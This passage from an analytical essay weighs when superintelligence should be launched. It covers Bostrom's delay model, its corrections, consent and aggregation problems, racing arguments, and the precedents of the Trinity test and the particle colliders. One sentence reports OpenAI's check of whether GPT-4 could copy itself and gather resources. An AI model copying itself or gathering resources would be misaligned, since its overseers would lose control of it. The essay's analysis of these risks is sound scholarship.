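| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
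|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow safety progress can favour an early launch, because people would die while waiting for small reductions in risk. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the formula would favour launching at any risk below about 69%.

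Life expectancy also changes little around the best launch date. In the eight-month case, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting for the best date adds less than one year. Waiting five years would lower life expectancy by about 2% but cut the risk of extinction to 12%. Anyone who cares even a little about something the model omits could reasonably choose a much later date.

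A more serious problem is the constant death rate of 2.5% a year. At that rate, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year of waiting, but the true number is 62 million. The rate gives the right average lifespan but has too many people dying early, when most deaths happen in old age.

One day's delay lets 170,000 people die. A launch with an 80% chance of success would have saved at most 136,000 of them on average. But if the 20% risk of failure is falling by 10% a year, one day of safety work lowers it by about 0.0058 percentage points. Across eight billion people, that prevents about 460,000 expected deaths, so the delay saves far more lives than it loses. Using the true death rate in Bostrom's formula raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. The correct figure would be somewhat lower, because people alive today would grow older during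 the wait and die at a higher rate.

### Discounting and diminishing returns

Most people would rather have a good year soon than an equally good year five centuries from now. Bostrom allows for this by discounting future years by 3% annually, so a year of life 23 years away counts about half as much as one today. The 1,400-year life is then worth about 33 present years, and the ordinary 40-year life about 18. This makes the life with superintelligence worth more than the ordinary one by a factor of less than two, instead of 35.

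He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. This turns the calculation into one about quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which are years of life weighted by how good they are. Finally, he allows for diminishing returns, since ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. The delays below are Bostrom's, and the limits follow from his formulas:

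| Assumptions, each added to those above | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best delay if a 20% risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | None |
| Diminishing returns | 61% | 1.1 years |

Correcting the death rate matters less in these later versions, because much of the reason to hurry is impatience for a better life. The correction would change the "none" in the third row to about two years.

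The allowance for diminishing returns is quite small. Bostrom uses a typical value from health economics, under which doubling someone's discounted QALYs makes her life 1.67 times as valuable to her. She would refuse a coin flip between that doubling and immediate death, as most people would. But she would accept a 40% chance of death for the same gain, because 0.60 × 1.67 is just over 1. If most people would refuse that gamble too, the model still overstates their willingness to take risks.

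### A pause near the end

The pace of safety research may vary. Until superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore considers a case in which the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system exists, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk to about 10%. If it starts at 5%, the best pause is less than four months.

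If safety improves fastest in the final stage of development, it can make sense to reach that stage sooner and then pause, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose superintelligence is five years away, but developers could build it immediately. With a 20% risk, the best choice in the model is to build it now and then pause for 1.3 years.

The rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured how quickly researchers could make a superintelligence safer. The strategy would also fail if developers rushed to build the system and then couldn't pause. Bostrom thinks the leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore probably need an agreement between competitors or action by governments.

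He also adds safety tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The people in charge can then launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't. In one scenario, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%, but adds almost two years to the average wait. The benefit depends on whether the people in charge would delay a launch after a failed test.

### Who gains from speed

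Bostrom acknowledges that no single launch date is best for everyone, and under his formula people's interests could conflict sharply. Suppose again that the risk falls by 10% a year. An old man with a 10% chance of dying each year would maximise his expected lifespan by launching as soon as the risk fell below about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old woman already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to give everyone. Waiting another year shortens her expected lifespan by almost nothing, so she would do better to wait until the risk was very small or she began to age.

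People who are poor or miserable also have more reason to hurry, since they have less to lose and might gain a much better life. Bostrom thinks this holds even though poor countries have younger populations and young people can wait longer. His reason is that people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, though the gap is smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth.

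Many philosophers think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Since the old, the sick and the poor gain most from building superintelligence quickly, giving them priority generally shortens the best delay. One could reply that an 80-year-old has already had a full life, unlike a child who dies at six. If years beyond about 70 added little value, the best delay would become much longer.

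Bostrom disagrees with this "full cup" view. He suspects that extra years seem less valuable in old age because they often bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that an 80-year-old's next decade matters as much as a child's, especially when the gamble puts the child's life at risk.

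The conflict also affects who should decide. Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group could have its own reasons to wait, and superintelligence might never be launched. A board of elderly billionaires might be biased toward launching sooner.

### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk people should accept to get richer. In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. A planner acting for everyone can permanently switch the AI off at any time. She should do so when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from the 1% risk then equals the gain from 10% growth. Jones starts this ratio at about six, and it rises as people get richer because extra money matters less to them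 and staying alive matters more.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same amount, the ratio reaches ten only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative extinction risk is about 33%. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of about 4%.

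Jones also considers an AI that lowers death rates, and Bostrom notes that this greatly increases the risk worth taking, because a rich person may gain little from another car but a lot from another 50 years of life. The case for a large gamble therefore rests mainly on longer life. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* and adds that the economy can grow without AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept even more.

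In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones asks what people should pay to make AI safer. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP annually, depending on how well the spending works. Jones finds that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. In an early draft, he compared this with the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

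Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

Bostrom's formula also shows how valuable spending on safety research could be. If it made a 20% risk fall by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best launch date would be 2.6 years away, with a remaining risk of about 3%. Life expectancy would rise by about 150 years, from 1,121 to 1,271, while choosing the best date at the old rate added less than one year. People who disagree about when to launch should still be able to agree on funding safety research.

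### Unequal access, other cures and fates worse than death

In Bostrom's models, everyone benefits from a successful launch. Commenters on his paper objected that rich people or powerful countries might keep the best treatments for themselves. Suppose only one person in ten gets the 1,400-year life and everyone else still has 40 years. The average after a successful launch is 176 years, so launching raises average life expectancy at any risk below about 77%. But if people already know who will be in that tenth, the others face the risk and gain nothing. If the excluded people are also the poorest, giving priority to the worst off would favour never launching, the opposite of Bostrom's conclusion.

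Treatments might spread, as vaccines and mobile phones did, and a ten-year wait for a cure is much better than no cure. Bostrom leaves these questions out of his paper, but the argument that poor people should want an early launch depends on their getting the treatments.

Bostrom accepts that the answer could change greatly if people might also live longer without superintelligence. If people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, they might wait 50 years for a safer launch, because their risk of dying during that wait would be lower than the risk over ten years today. One commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

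Longer lives might justify only a fairly short delay. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, death rates fall to those of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as developers can build superintelligence. Starting from a 20% risk, the best pause is still only 1.3 years at a 3% discount rate, but 5.1 years at 1.5%. A cure for ageing would therefore strengthen the case for waiting most among people who care a lot about the distant future.

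The models also treat death as the worst outcome. Another commenter feared that a small group might control superintelligence and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose a launch has an 80% chance of giving people 1,400 good years, and some of the remaining 20% is a chance of 1,400 terrible years. If a terrible year is as bad as a good year is good, the launch still has a high expected value. If it is ten times as bad, an 8% chance of this outcome cancels the whole benefit:

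0.80 × 1,400 − 0.08 × 14,000 = 0

Nobody has a reliable estimate of either number. Bostrom also points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than his limits suggest.

### From a best date to a policy

Nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and a badly designed pause might make things worse. Bostrom warns that governments might pause too early and be unwilling to pause again when it would help more. Research could move into secret military programmes, or computers could improve so much during the pause that AI advanced very suddenly afterwards. A temporary ban could also become permanent. These dangers are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, and hurrying is also dangerous.

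Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He also told commenters that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may form part of a more plausible view. Häggström calls the paper's statement of its limits "a kind of deniability clause" and thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before one that includes future generations. Some readers have taken the paper as advice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) under a heading that included the words "we should go for it". Anthropic is one of the companies deciding whether to build superintelligence.

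Another commenter objected that a planner, rather than the patient, seemed to be deciding whether to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can analyse the options without settling who should choose. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but a favourable result wouldn't mean the patient had consented.

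## Expected-value models: how other people's preferences and judgements enter

Jan Kulveit, the AI safety researcher whose comment accused Bostrom of letting a planner decide for the patient, also thought the calculation left out most of what the patient wants. People want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. A count of QALYs includes none of this. A heart patient with good odds might still put off an operation until after his daughter's wedding, and a surgeon who looked only at the patient's expected years of life would call that a mistake.

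Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences but doubted that all of them would change the result. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchild's sake, but the grandchild may want an earlier one for her grandmother's sake, so he suspects that concern for relatives roughly cancels out. On the wish to understand the world, he said that most people already can't explain how their devices work, and that AI might explain things better. He had no similar answer to the wish that the world not end. He said it belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had put off and might never write.

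Häggström also complains that the paper mostly ignores people's preferences. He cares about future generations, and the cancelling argument doesn't cover them, since people who don't exist yet can't want an earlier launch for his sake. He separately objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and calls the omission shockingly elitist. Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he does oppose trying to give people very long lives when doing so carries a 95% chance that everyone dies.

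Bostrom's defence is that one can analyse a choice without saying who should make it. This works better against Häggström's objection than against Kulveit's. An economist can estimate whether a bridge is worth building without claiming any right to build it. But the estimate will be wrong if it leaves out the value residents place on a view the bridge would spoil.

Bostrom doesn't claim that his results match what people say they want. Besides the reasons given in the first section, such as love for a grandchild, he notes that people disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is and how good life would be afterwards, and that some want it sooner for glory, profit or influence. A planner might reasonably correct someone who has misread the odds, but would find it much harder to justify correcting someone who understands them and would give up some of their own years for a grandchild.

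### Concern for people not yet born

Another commenter defended Bostrom by arguing that most people care mainly about those now alive: themselves, their families and their friends. The commenter's evidence was that birth rates are falling worldwide, people discount even their own futures when they handle money, and nearly all political debate is about the living. The commenter also cited a survey in which people didn't rate extinction as uniquely bad. If the commenter is right, adding people's real preferences to the model would change little.

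The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a couple who decide against a third child may still care a great deal whether humanity survives. One of the paper's harshest critics replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. The critic also thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to live happily. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current residents than on such long-term projects, and that they leave debts to later generations. Both may be right, since people can care less about future generations than about their own and still care very much that future generations exist.

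The critic also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Suppose an alchemist in the year 1300 had offered the world a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years and a 95% chance of killing them all. If people then had about 30 years left on average, the potion would have raised their remaining life expectancy to 70 years. A planner who counted only people alive at the time would have had everyone drink it, and very probably nobody alive today would have been born.

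Even a modest concern for future people can change the best launch date a great deal. One reader of Bostrom's paper reprogrammed his basic timing model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. The method is simple, and the reader calls it crude: find the launch date that gives the living the most years, then keep waiting until the wait has cost them a tenth of those years. In the case where a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from eight months to about 11 years. The last row below applies the same method to a larger sacrifice:

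| Share of life expectancy given up | Delay | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 18.6% | 1,120 years |
| 10% | 11 years | 6.3% | 1,008 years |
| 50% | 38 years | 0.4% | 560 years |

Giving up the first 10% removes about two-thirds of the risk. Giving up another 40% removes only six more percentage points, so people who care moderately about the future would get most of the available safety without waiting for decades. But the 10% is an assumption, and the reader had no evidence that people would agree to it.

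The sacrifice would also be very uneven. In the model, about 24% of people die during the 11-year wait and lose their chance of a longer life. Anyone sure to survive the wait gains from it, because they can expect about 1,320 more years instead of 1,140. So if a healthy 20-year-old offers to give up a tenth of humanity's life expectancy, most of the years lost would be other people's.

The 24% is too high because Bostrom's model overstates the death rate. With the true rate, the same sacrifice would lengthen the delay to about 35 years, or somewhat less because people would age during it.

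### Preferences that might not count

A planner who includes preferences has to decide whether to include all of them. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, argued in the 1970s that some should be left out. He counted what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, and he excluded hostile preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice.

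Some people's views on superintelligence rest on plain mistakes. Someone who supports it because he thinks it is a faster search engine would probably want to be corrected before anyone counted his support. But the most important fact is the risk of catastrophe, and one commenter on Bostrom's paper observed that experts' estimates of it run from 1% to 99%. If a planner could dismiss people as misinformed for disagreeing with the planner's estimate, the planner could get any result. Harsanyi's test works best for facts that somebody can check, such as whether a company has published its safety results.

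Hostile preferences are easier to recognise. Someone may want his country to build superintelligence first in order to humiliate a neighbouring country. Under Harsanyi's rule, the planner gives no weight to that wish but still counts the man's interest in staying alive.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude a much larger group, which he called external preferences. These are preferences about what other people get, whereas personal preferences are about what one gets oneself. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts these non-swimmers' wishes, the swimmers get extra weight merely because other people approve of them.

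The same thing could happen with a launch date. A child with six loving relatives would count once for herself and again through each relative who wants her to be safe, while an orphan with identical prospects would count only once. Dworkin's rule would treat the two children equally. It would also exclude some opposition to superintelligence. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper noted that many religious and conservative people find biological immortality repellent. A woman who doesn't want to live for 1,000 years has a personal preference, and she could presumably refuse the treatment. Her wish that nobody else live that long is an external preference, which Dworkin's rule would exclude.

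But concern for future generations is also an external preference, so excluding it would cancel the voluntary sacrifice that delayed the launch from eight months to 11 years. A planner could compensate by counting future people's interests directly, but the person-affecting view rules that out. Combining that view with Dworkin's rule would give future people no weight at all, which seems a good reason not to combine them.

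Dworkin doubted that any vote could separate the two kinds of preference, because a ballot doesn't record why people voted as they did. This was one reason he wanted individual rights that a majority can't override.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The claim that superintelligence should be built if everyone wants it relies on a version of the Pareto principle based on people's preferences rather than their well-being. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that people can prefer the same option for reasons that contradict each other.

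Mongin imagines a poor country with old crafts and a gentle way of life, separated by a river from a fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation offers to pay for a bridge. One group of citizens wants it because they are sick of the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and people. Everyone else loves the old way of life and wants the bridge because they expect it to make life a bit more convenient and change little else. They all want the bridge, but one group is badly wrong about what it will do. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and thinks the organisation should give it no weight. He doesn't conclude that the bridge is a bad idea or that anyone is irrational.

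People could agree about superintelligence in the same way. Consider a traditionalist who wants cures for disease in a society that otherwise stays as it is, and a revolutionary who wants society to change completely. They give these values to the two possible results of a launch, with zero for no launch:

| | Society stays much the same | Society changes completely |
|---|---|---|
| Traditionalist | +10 | −20 |
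| Revolutionary | −20 | +10 |

The traditionalist thinks there is an 80% chance that society will stay much the same. The revolutionary thinks there is an 80% chance that it will change completely. Each therefore expects to gain from a launch:

0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 20 = +4

They both vote in favour, and their forecasts add up to +8. But whatever happens, one gains 10 and the other loses 20, so the actual total is −10. A memorial essay, *Philippe Mongin*, mentions a case that may be closer to current politics, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident. Two governments might likewise both prefer an AI race to a treaty because each expects to win.

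This weakens an argument that a company could take from Frick, that a launch is justified if it improves everyone's prospects. In Frick's example, the children all face the same known odds from the vaccine. People don't agree on the odds for superintelligence, and if a company let each person use their own estimate, everyone could support a launch that is bound to disappoint many of them.

One could reply that people may consent for whatever reasons they like. If the traditionalist and the revolutionary both agree to the launch, neither can easily complain that the other forced it on them. Mongin can accept this, because he separates the democratic idea that citizens' decisions should take effect from the claim that satisfying their preferences makes them better off. The philosopher John Broome makes a similar distinction in a 1991 passage reproduced by Stafforini, calling the Pareto principle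 "an ill-begotten hybrid" of preferences and general good. So a unanimous vote might give a company permission to build superintelligence without being good evidence that people would benefit.

### The highest risk each person would accept

People who agree about the odds may still disagree about whether to take the gamble. Aaronson's Faust parameter is a simple way to describe this difference. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defined it more narrowly than in the version Häggström recounts, as the chance of an existential catastrophe someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang. He did not have longer life in mind. A person who cared little for physics but was dying of cancer might accept only a small risk for the answers but a large one for a cure.

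In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson pointed out that he had never said his own figure of 2% was his estimate of the danger, as some readers had assumed. He then estimated that the race to build generative AI had about a 2% chance, coincidentally the same figure, of playing a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

Here the parameter will cover any benefit a person hopes to gain from superintelligence, including a longer life. Suppose five people have limits of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and the real risk is 3%. Whether they go ahead depends entirely on how they decide:

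| Rule | Highest risk it allows | Result when the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | Stop |
| A majority must agree | 1% | Stop |
| Average the five limits | 5.2% | Go ahead |
| Anyone able to build may do so | 20% | Go ahead |

Three of the five would refuse, so the project fails both a unanimous vote and a majority vote. If the person with the 20% limit can build superintelligence alone, the project goes ahead regardless of the other four limits. Averaging doesn't protect the majority either, because the boldest person's limit makes up more than three-quarters of the sum of the five limits. A planner who averages people's attitudes to risk can therefore end up close to the view of whoever is most willing to gamble.

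Companies that build superintelligence probably accept more risk than most people would. Someone who would accept only a 0.01% chance of extinction is unlikely to start such a company or stay at one for long. Adding more companies makes this worse, because a new company can raise the highest risk that any builder would accept but can't lower it.

### Other people's judgements as evidence

So far the five people have known the real risk. In practice each developer has to estimate it, and a cautious developer with a low estimate may go ahead when a bold one with a high estimate would stop. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if each person can act alone and relies on their own judgement, somebody will act more often than they should, even when everyone wants only what is best for the group. Whoever acts is likely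 to be the person who most overestimated the benefits or underestimated the harm.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this with the winner's curse at auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else in the room thought the item was worth less. Schubert (2022) gives the example of introducing rabbits to Australia, which took only one person who thought it was a good idea.

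Suppose a system is too dangerous to launch, and each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them launches is:

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

The chance of a mistaken launch would be 19% with two developers and 41% with five. If at least six of the ten developers had to agree before a launch, the chance would fall to about 0.015%.

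Real developers don't make independent mistakes, because they use similar methods, read the same research and hire one another's staff. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong launch would be 10% whether one developer or all ten had to approve it. The real chance is presumably between 10% and 65%, so the 65% is best read as a warning about the number of developers, not as a forecast. The same arithmetic counts against giving everyone a veto. If a system is safe and each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking it, a universal veto would block it 65% of the time.

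Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. A group could follow it by voting, by talking before anyone acts, or by a custom of deferring to the others. A developer could also apply it privately, by asking why nobody else has launched. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and five developers each run an independent test that gives the right answer 60% of the time. A developer whose result is "safe" should put the chance of safety at 60%. If she learns that the other four results were all "dangerous", she should lower it to about 23%.

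She can do this only if the others share their results, and their conclusions alone may not be enough. Mongin uses a puzzle about drawing balls from an urn to show that an observer should sometimes reject a judgement that everyone shares. Something similar could happen with safety tests. Suppose a system has two parts, each with a 1% chance of a hidden fault, and it fails catastrophically only if both are faulty. A different tester examines each part, and both find a fault. Neither knows what the other found, so each reports a 1% risk of catastrophe. A regulator who sees these reports should realise that both parts are faulty and the system is certain to fail, because a tester who had found no fault would have reported zero. Averaging the reports would give a risk of only 1%.

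Most non-participants have no test results to share, so a farmer's opposition to superintelligence gives a developer little new evidence about whether its safety methods work, while doubts from a rival's engineers may give it a lot. The public knows more about other parts of the calculation, such as whether people want the benefits on offer and how a failure would affect them. A company that treats other people's judgements only as evidence about safety will therefore listen mainly to experts. That would satisfy the principle of conformity if only the experts could launch, but it would leave almost everyone else without a say.

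Conformity also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply, defends acting without the group's approval. A scientist who publishes an unpopular result may be the only one who is right, and a doctor who had to wait for all her colleagues to agree might never try a new treatment. Independent action works well when a mistake is small and others can learn from it. Neither is true of extinction, so a person could favour independent action almost everywhere else and still want developers to seek agreement before launching a superintelligence.

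### The reply from racing developers

A developer might accept all of this and still refuse to wait for the others, because if it stops, a more reckless company or country may build superintelligence instead. Bostrom lists this as one way a pause could go wrong, with work shifting to "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". Amodei has a similar worry about authoritarian governments.

The reply can be correct. Suppose a careful company could launch now with a 3% risk of extinction, which would end the race. If it holds back, there is an 80% chance that a careless rival will launch with a 6% risk. Holding back then leaves a total risk of:

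0.80 × 6% = 4.8%

Launching is safer, even for people who would have refused a 3% risk if they could have had none. If the chance of the rival launching were below 50%, holding back would be safer.

But every company in the race can make this argument, and each tends to think of itself as the careful one, though they can't all be right. If two companies each believe the other is twice as dangerous, both will hurry, and their agreement that racing is the responsible choice will be spurious in Mongin's sense. The 80% could also fall if the careful company credibly promised to stop, since the rival may be rushing only because it expects that company to launch. And a company that hurries may do less safety work, which could raise its own risk above 3%.

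A company that says it is racing only to prevent something worse should, if it is sincere, want an enforceable agreement that stops everyone. If it uses the race to excuse its own speed and then lobbies against any such agreement, it is fair to doubt its sincerity. Nor does its argument show that the public has accepted the risk, since at best the company is choosing the less dangerous of two options that nobody agreed to.

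### Consent inside the sum and outside it

An expected-value model can include consent by treating its absence as a harm and subtracting a penalty. In Bostrom's basic case, launching after eight months gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches. Suppose a planner decides that gambling with someone's life without permission is as bad for that person as losing 100 years, which is more than most people live. Launching is still better by 980 years. When the expected benefits are this large, almost any finite penalty for ignoring people's wishes is too small to change the result.

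The alternative is to treat consent as a limit on what the expected-value sum can justify. A planner would first ask which options people have permitted, then choose the best of them. Doctors already work like this. If a patient refuses an operation, the surgeon doesn't perform it, however high its expected value.

An example from one reader of the paper makes some kind of limit hard to avoid. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die, so the reader imagined killing 97% of people to let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so this deal passes Bostrom's simplest test. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to judge a deadly lottery differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the two had the same consequences. Any such reason would have to come from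 outside the expected-value calculation, and an obvious candidate is whether people had agreed to the gamble.

A limit can greatly increase expected deaths, though. Suppose the five people with different Faust parameters each represent a fifth of the world's population, and the risk is 3% now and falls by 10% a year. A majority would consent once the risk reached 1%, after a little over ten years, but the most cautious fifth would not consent for 54 years. At today's death rate, about 650 million people would die before the majority agreed. If a successful launch prevented nearly all deaths, launching now would lead to 240 million expected deaths, and waiting for the majority would lead to about 720 million, including those expected from the launch itself.

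A planner who counted consent as one value in the expected-value calculation would probably launch now. A planner who required majority consent would have to wait, with an expected loss of 480 million lives. She could defend waiting by saying that many of those who died would have voted to wait and were entitled to refuse the gamble. That defence would be weaker for the people who voted to launch and died waiting.

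## Case studies: earlier decisions about hazardous technology

Scientists and governments have faced similar decisions before, though with much smaller risks. Physicists tested the first atomic bomb and switched on powerful particle colliders after satisfying themselves that doing so would not destroy the world. Outsiders won a say in disputes over genetic engineering, nuclear power and geoengineering.

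### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945, the Manhattan Project exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. Some of the project's physicists had worried that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might have spread through the whole atmosphere and killed everyone on Earth.

To rule out a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared how fast fusion adds energy to hot air with how fast the air loses energy as radiation. If the air always loses energy faster than it gains it, the reaction dies out. They calculated that the losses would be greater at any temperature, even if nitrogen reacted much more readily than anyone expected. They still called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

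Häggström finds this eerily similar to OpenAI's report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, added that the risks needed further research, and released it. The physicists' surviving report dates from August 1946, a year after the test, although Häggström's account suggests that the Manhattan Project's leaders had the warning beforehand. The project's physicists had done similar calculations earlier, and his main point still holds. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than later ones would be, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

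The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million. He said the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, suspected that Compton had made it up, and thought it far too high. But Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he did consider a risk of about that size acceptable to get the bomb during a world war. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

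The project was secret, so nobody outside it could object. Outsiders had little more influence after the war. Before an underwater bomb test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman warned Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a disaster looked very weak to an outsider. His warning reached General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything.

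The atmosphere didn't ignite, and physicists now know that it couldn't have, so the insiders were right about the physics. But they couldn't use physics to decide whether the bomb was worth a three-in-a-million risk to everyone, and a farmer in Brazil might have decided differently from an American at war.

### The particle colliders

In 1999 *Scientific American* described a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, would smash gold nuclei together to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. Alarmed readers asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it couldn't, but he raised the possibility that it might create a strangelet, a tiny lump of strange matter. In the worst case, a strangelet would convert all the ordinary matter it touched into more strange matter, until the Earth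 was a dense ball about 100 metres across.

Wilczek thought this disaster implausible too, but his letter prompted many press inquiries. According to Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the laboratory's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. One of them called the safety question absurd and suggested that the director had to take it seriously to protect the laboratory's reputation.

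The reviewers had strong theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets couldn't form. They also wanted evidence, which is hard to get when the experiment might destroy the planet, so they looked at the Moon. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck it for 4.5 billion years, and some of these collisions resemble the ones at RHIC. On the reviewers' most cautious assumptions, the Moon has been through about 10,000 times as many relevant collisions as RHIC would produce in ten years.

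This rules out a high risk, because if RHIC were likely to destroy the Earth, similar collisions would almost certainly have destroyed the Moon long ago. But suppose RHIC had a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The Moon would then have suffered one such disaster on average, and its chance of escaping would have been:

e<sup>−1</sup> ≈ 37%

So the Moon's survival is compatible with a risk of one in 10,000. The reviewers still said this result left "a comfortable margin of error".

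Kent multiplied the limits by the number of people at risk. With six billion people alive, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone means 600,000 expected deaths. A second team, in Europe, used the rate at which stars explode to get a much lower limit of one in 50 million, which still allows 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the European team called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

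These figures are upper limits on the risk, and Kent stresses that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. His complaint is that both teams at first offered the limits as reassurance on their own, and they weren't low enough for that. He compared them with British rules on nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that might kill about five people. The same number of expected deaths, spread over six billion people, gives a limit of:

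(1/1,000,000 × 5) / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10<sup>−15</sup> per year

That is about one in a million billion, and Kent would go lower still to allow for future generations.

Defenders of the colliders can reply that Kent's limit ignores what people might gain from physics. He partly accepts this, but the physicists had claimed that the risk was negligible, not that the benefits justified it. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also considered an "asteroid test". The chance of a large asteroid wiping out humanity is around one in a billion per year, so perhaps people shouldn't worry about a collider that adds less risk than that. Kent objects that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that everyone now alive will probably die within 120 years. This objection is weaker against Bostrom's argument about superintelligence,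 because he claims that the gamble might prevent many of the deaths that would otherwise happen, whereas no one expected RHIC to reduce the risk from asteroids.

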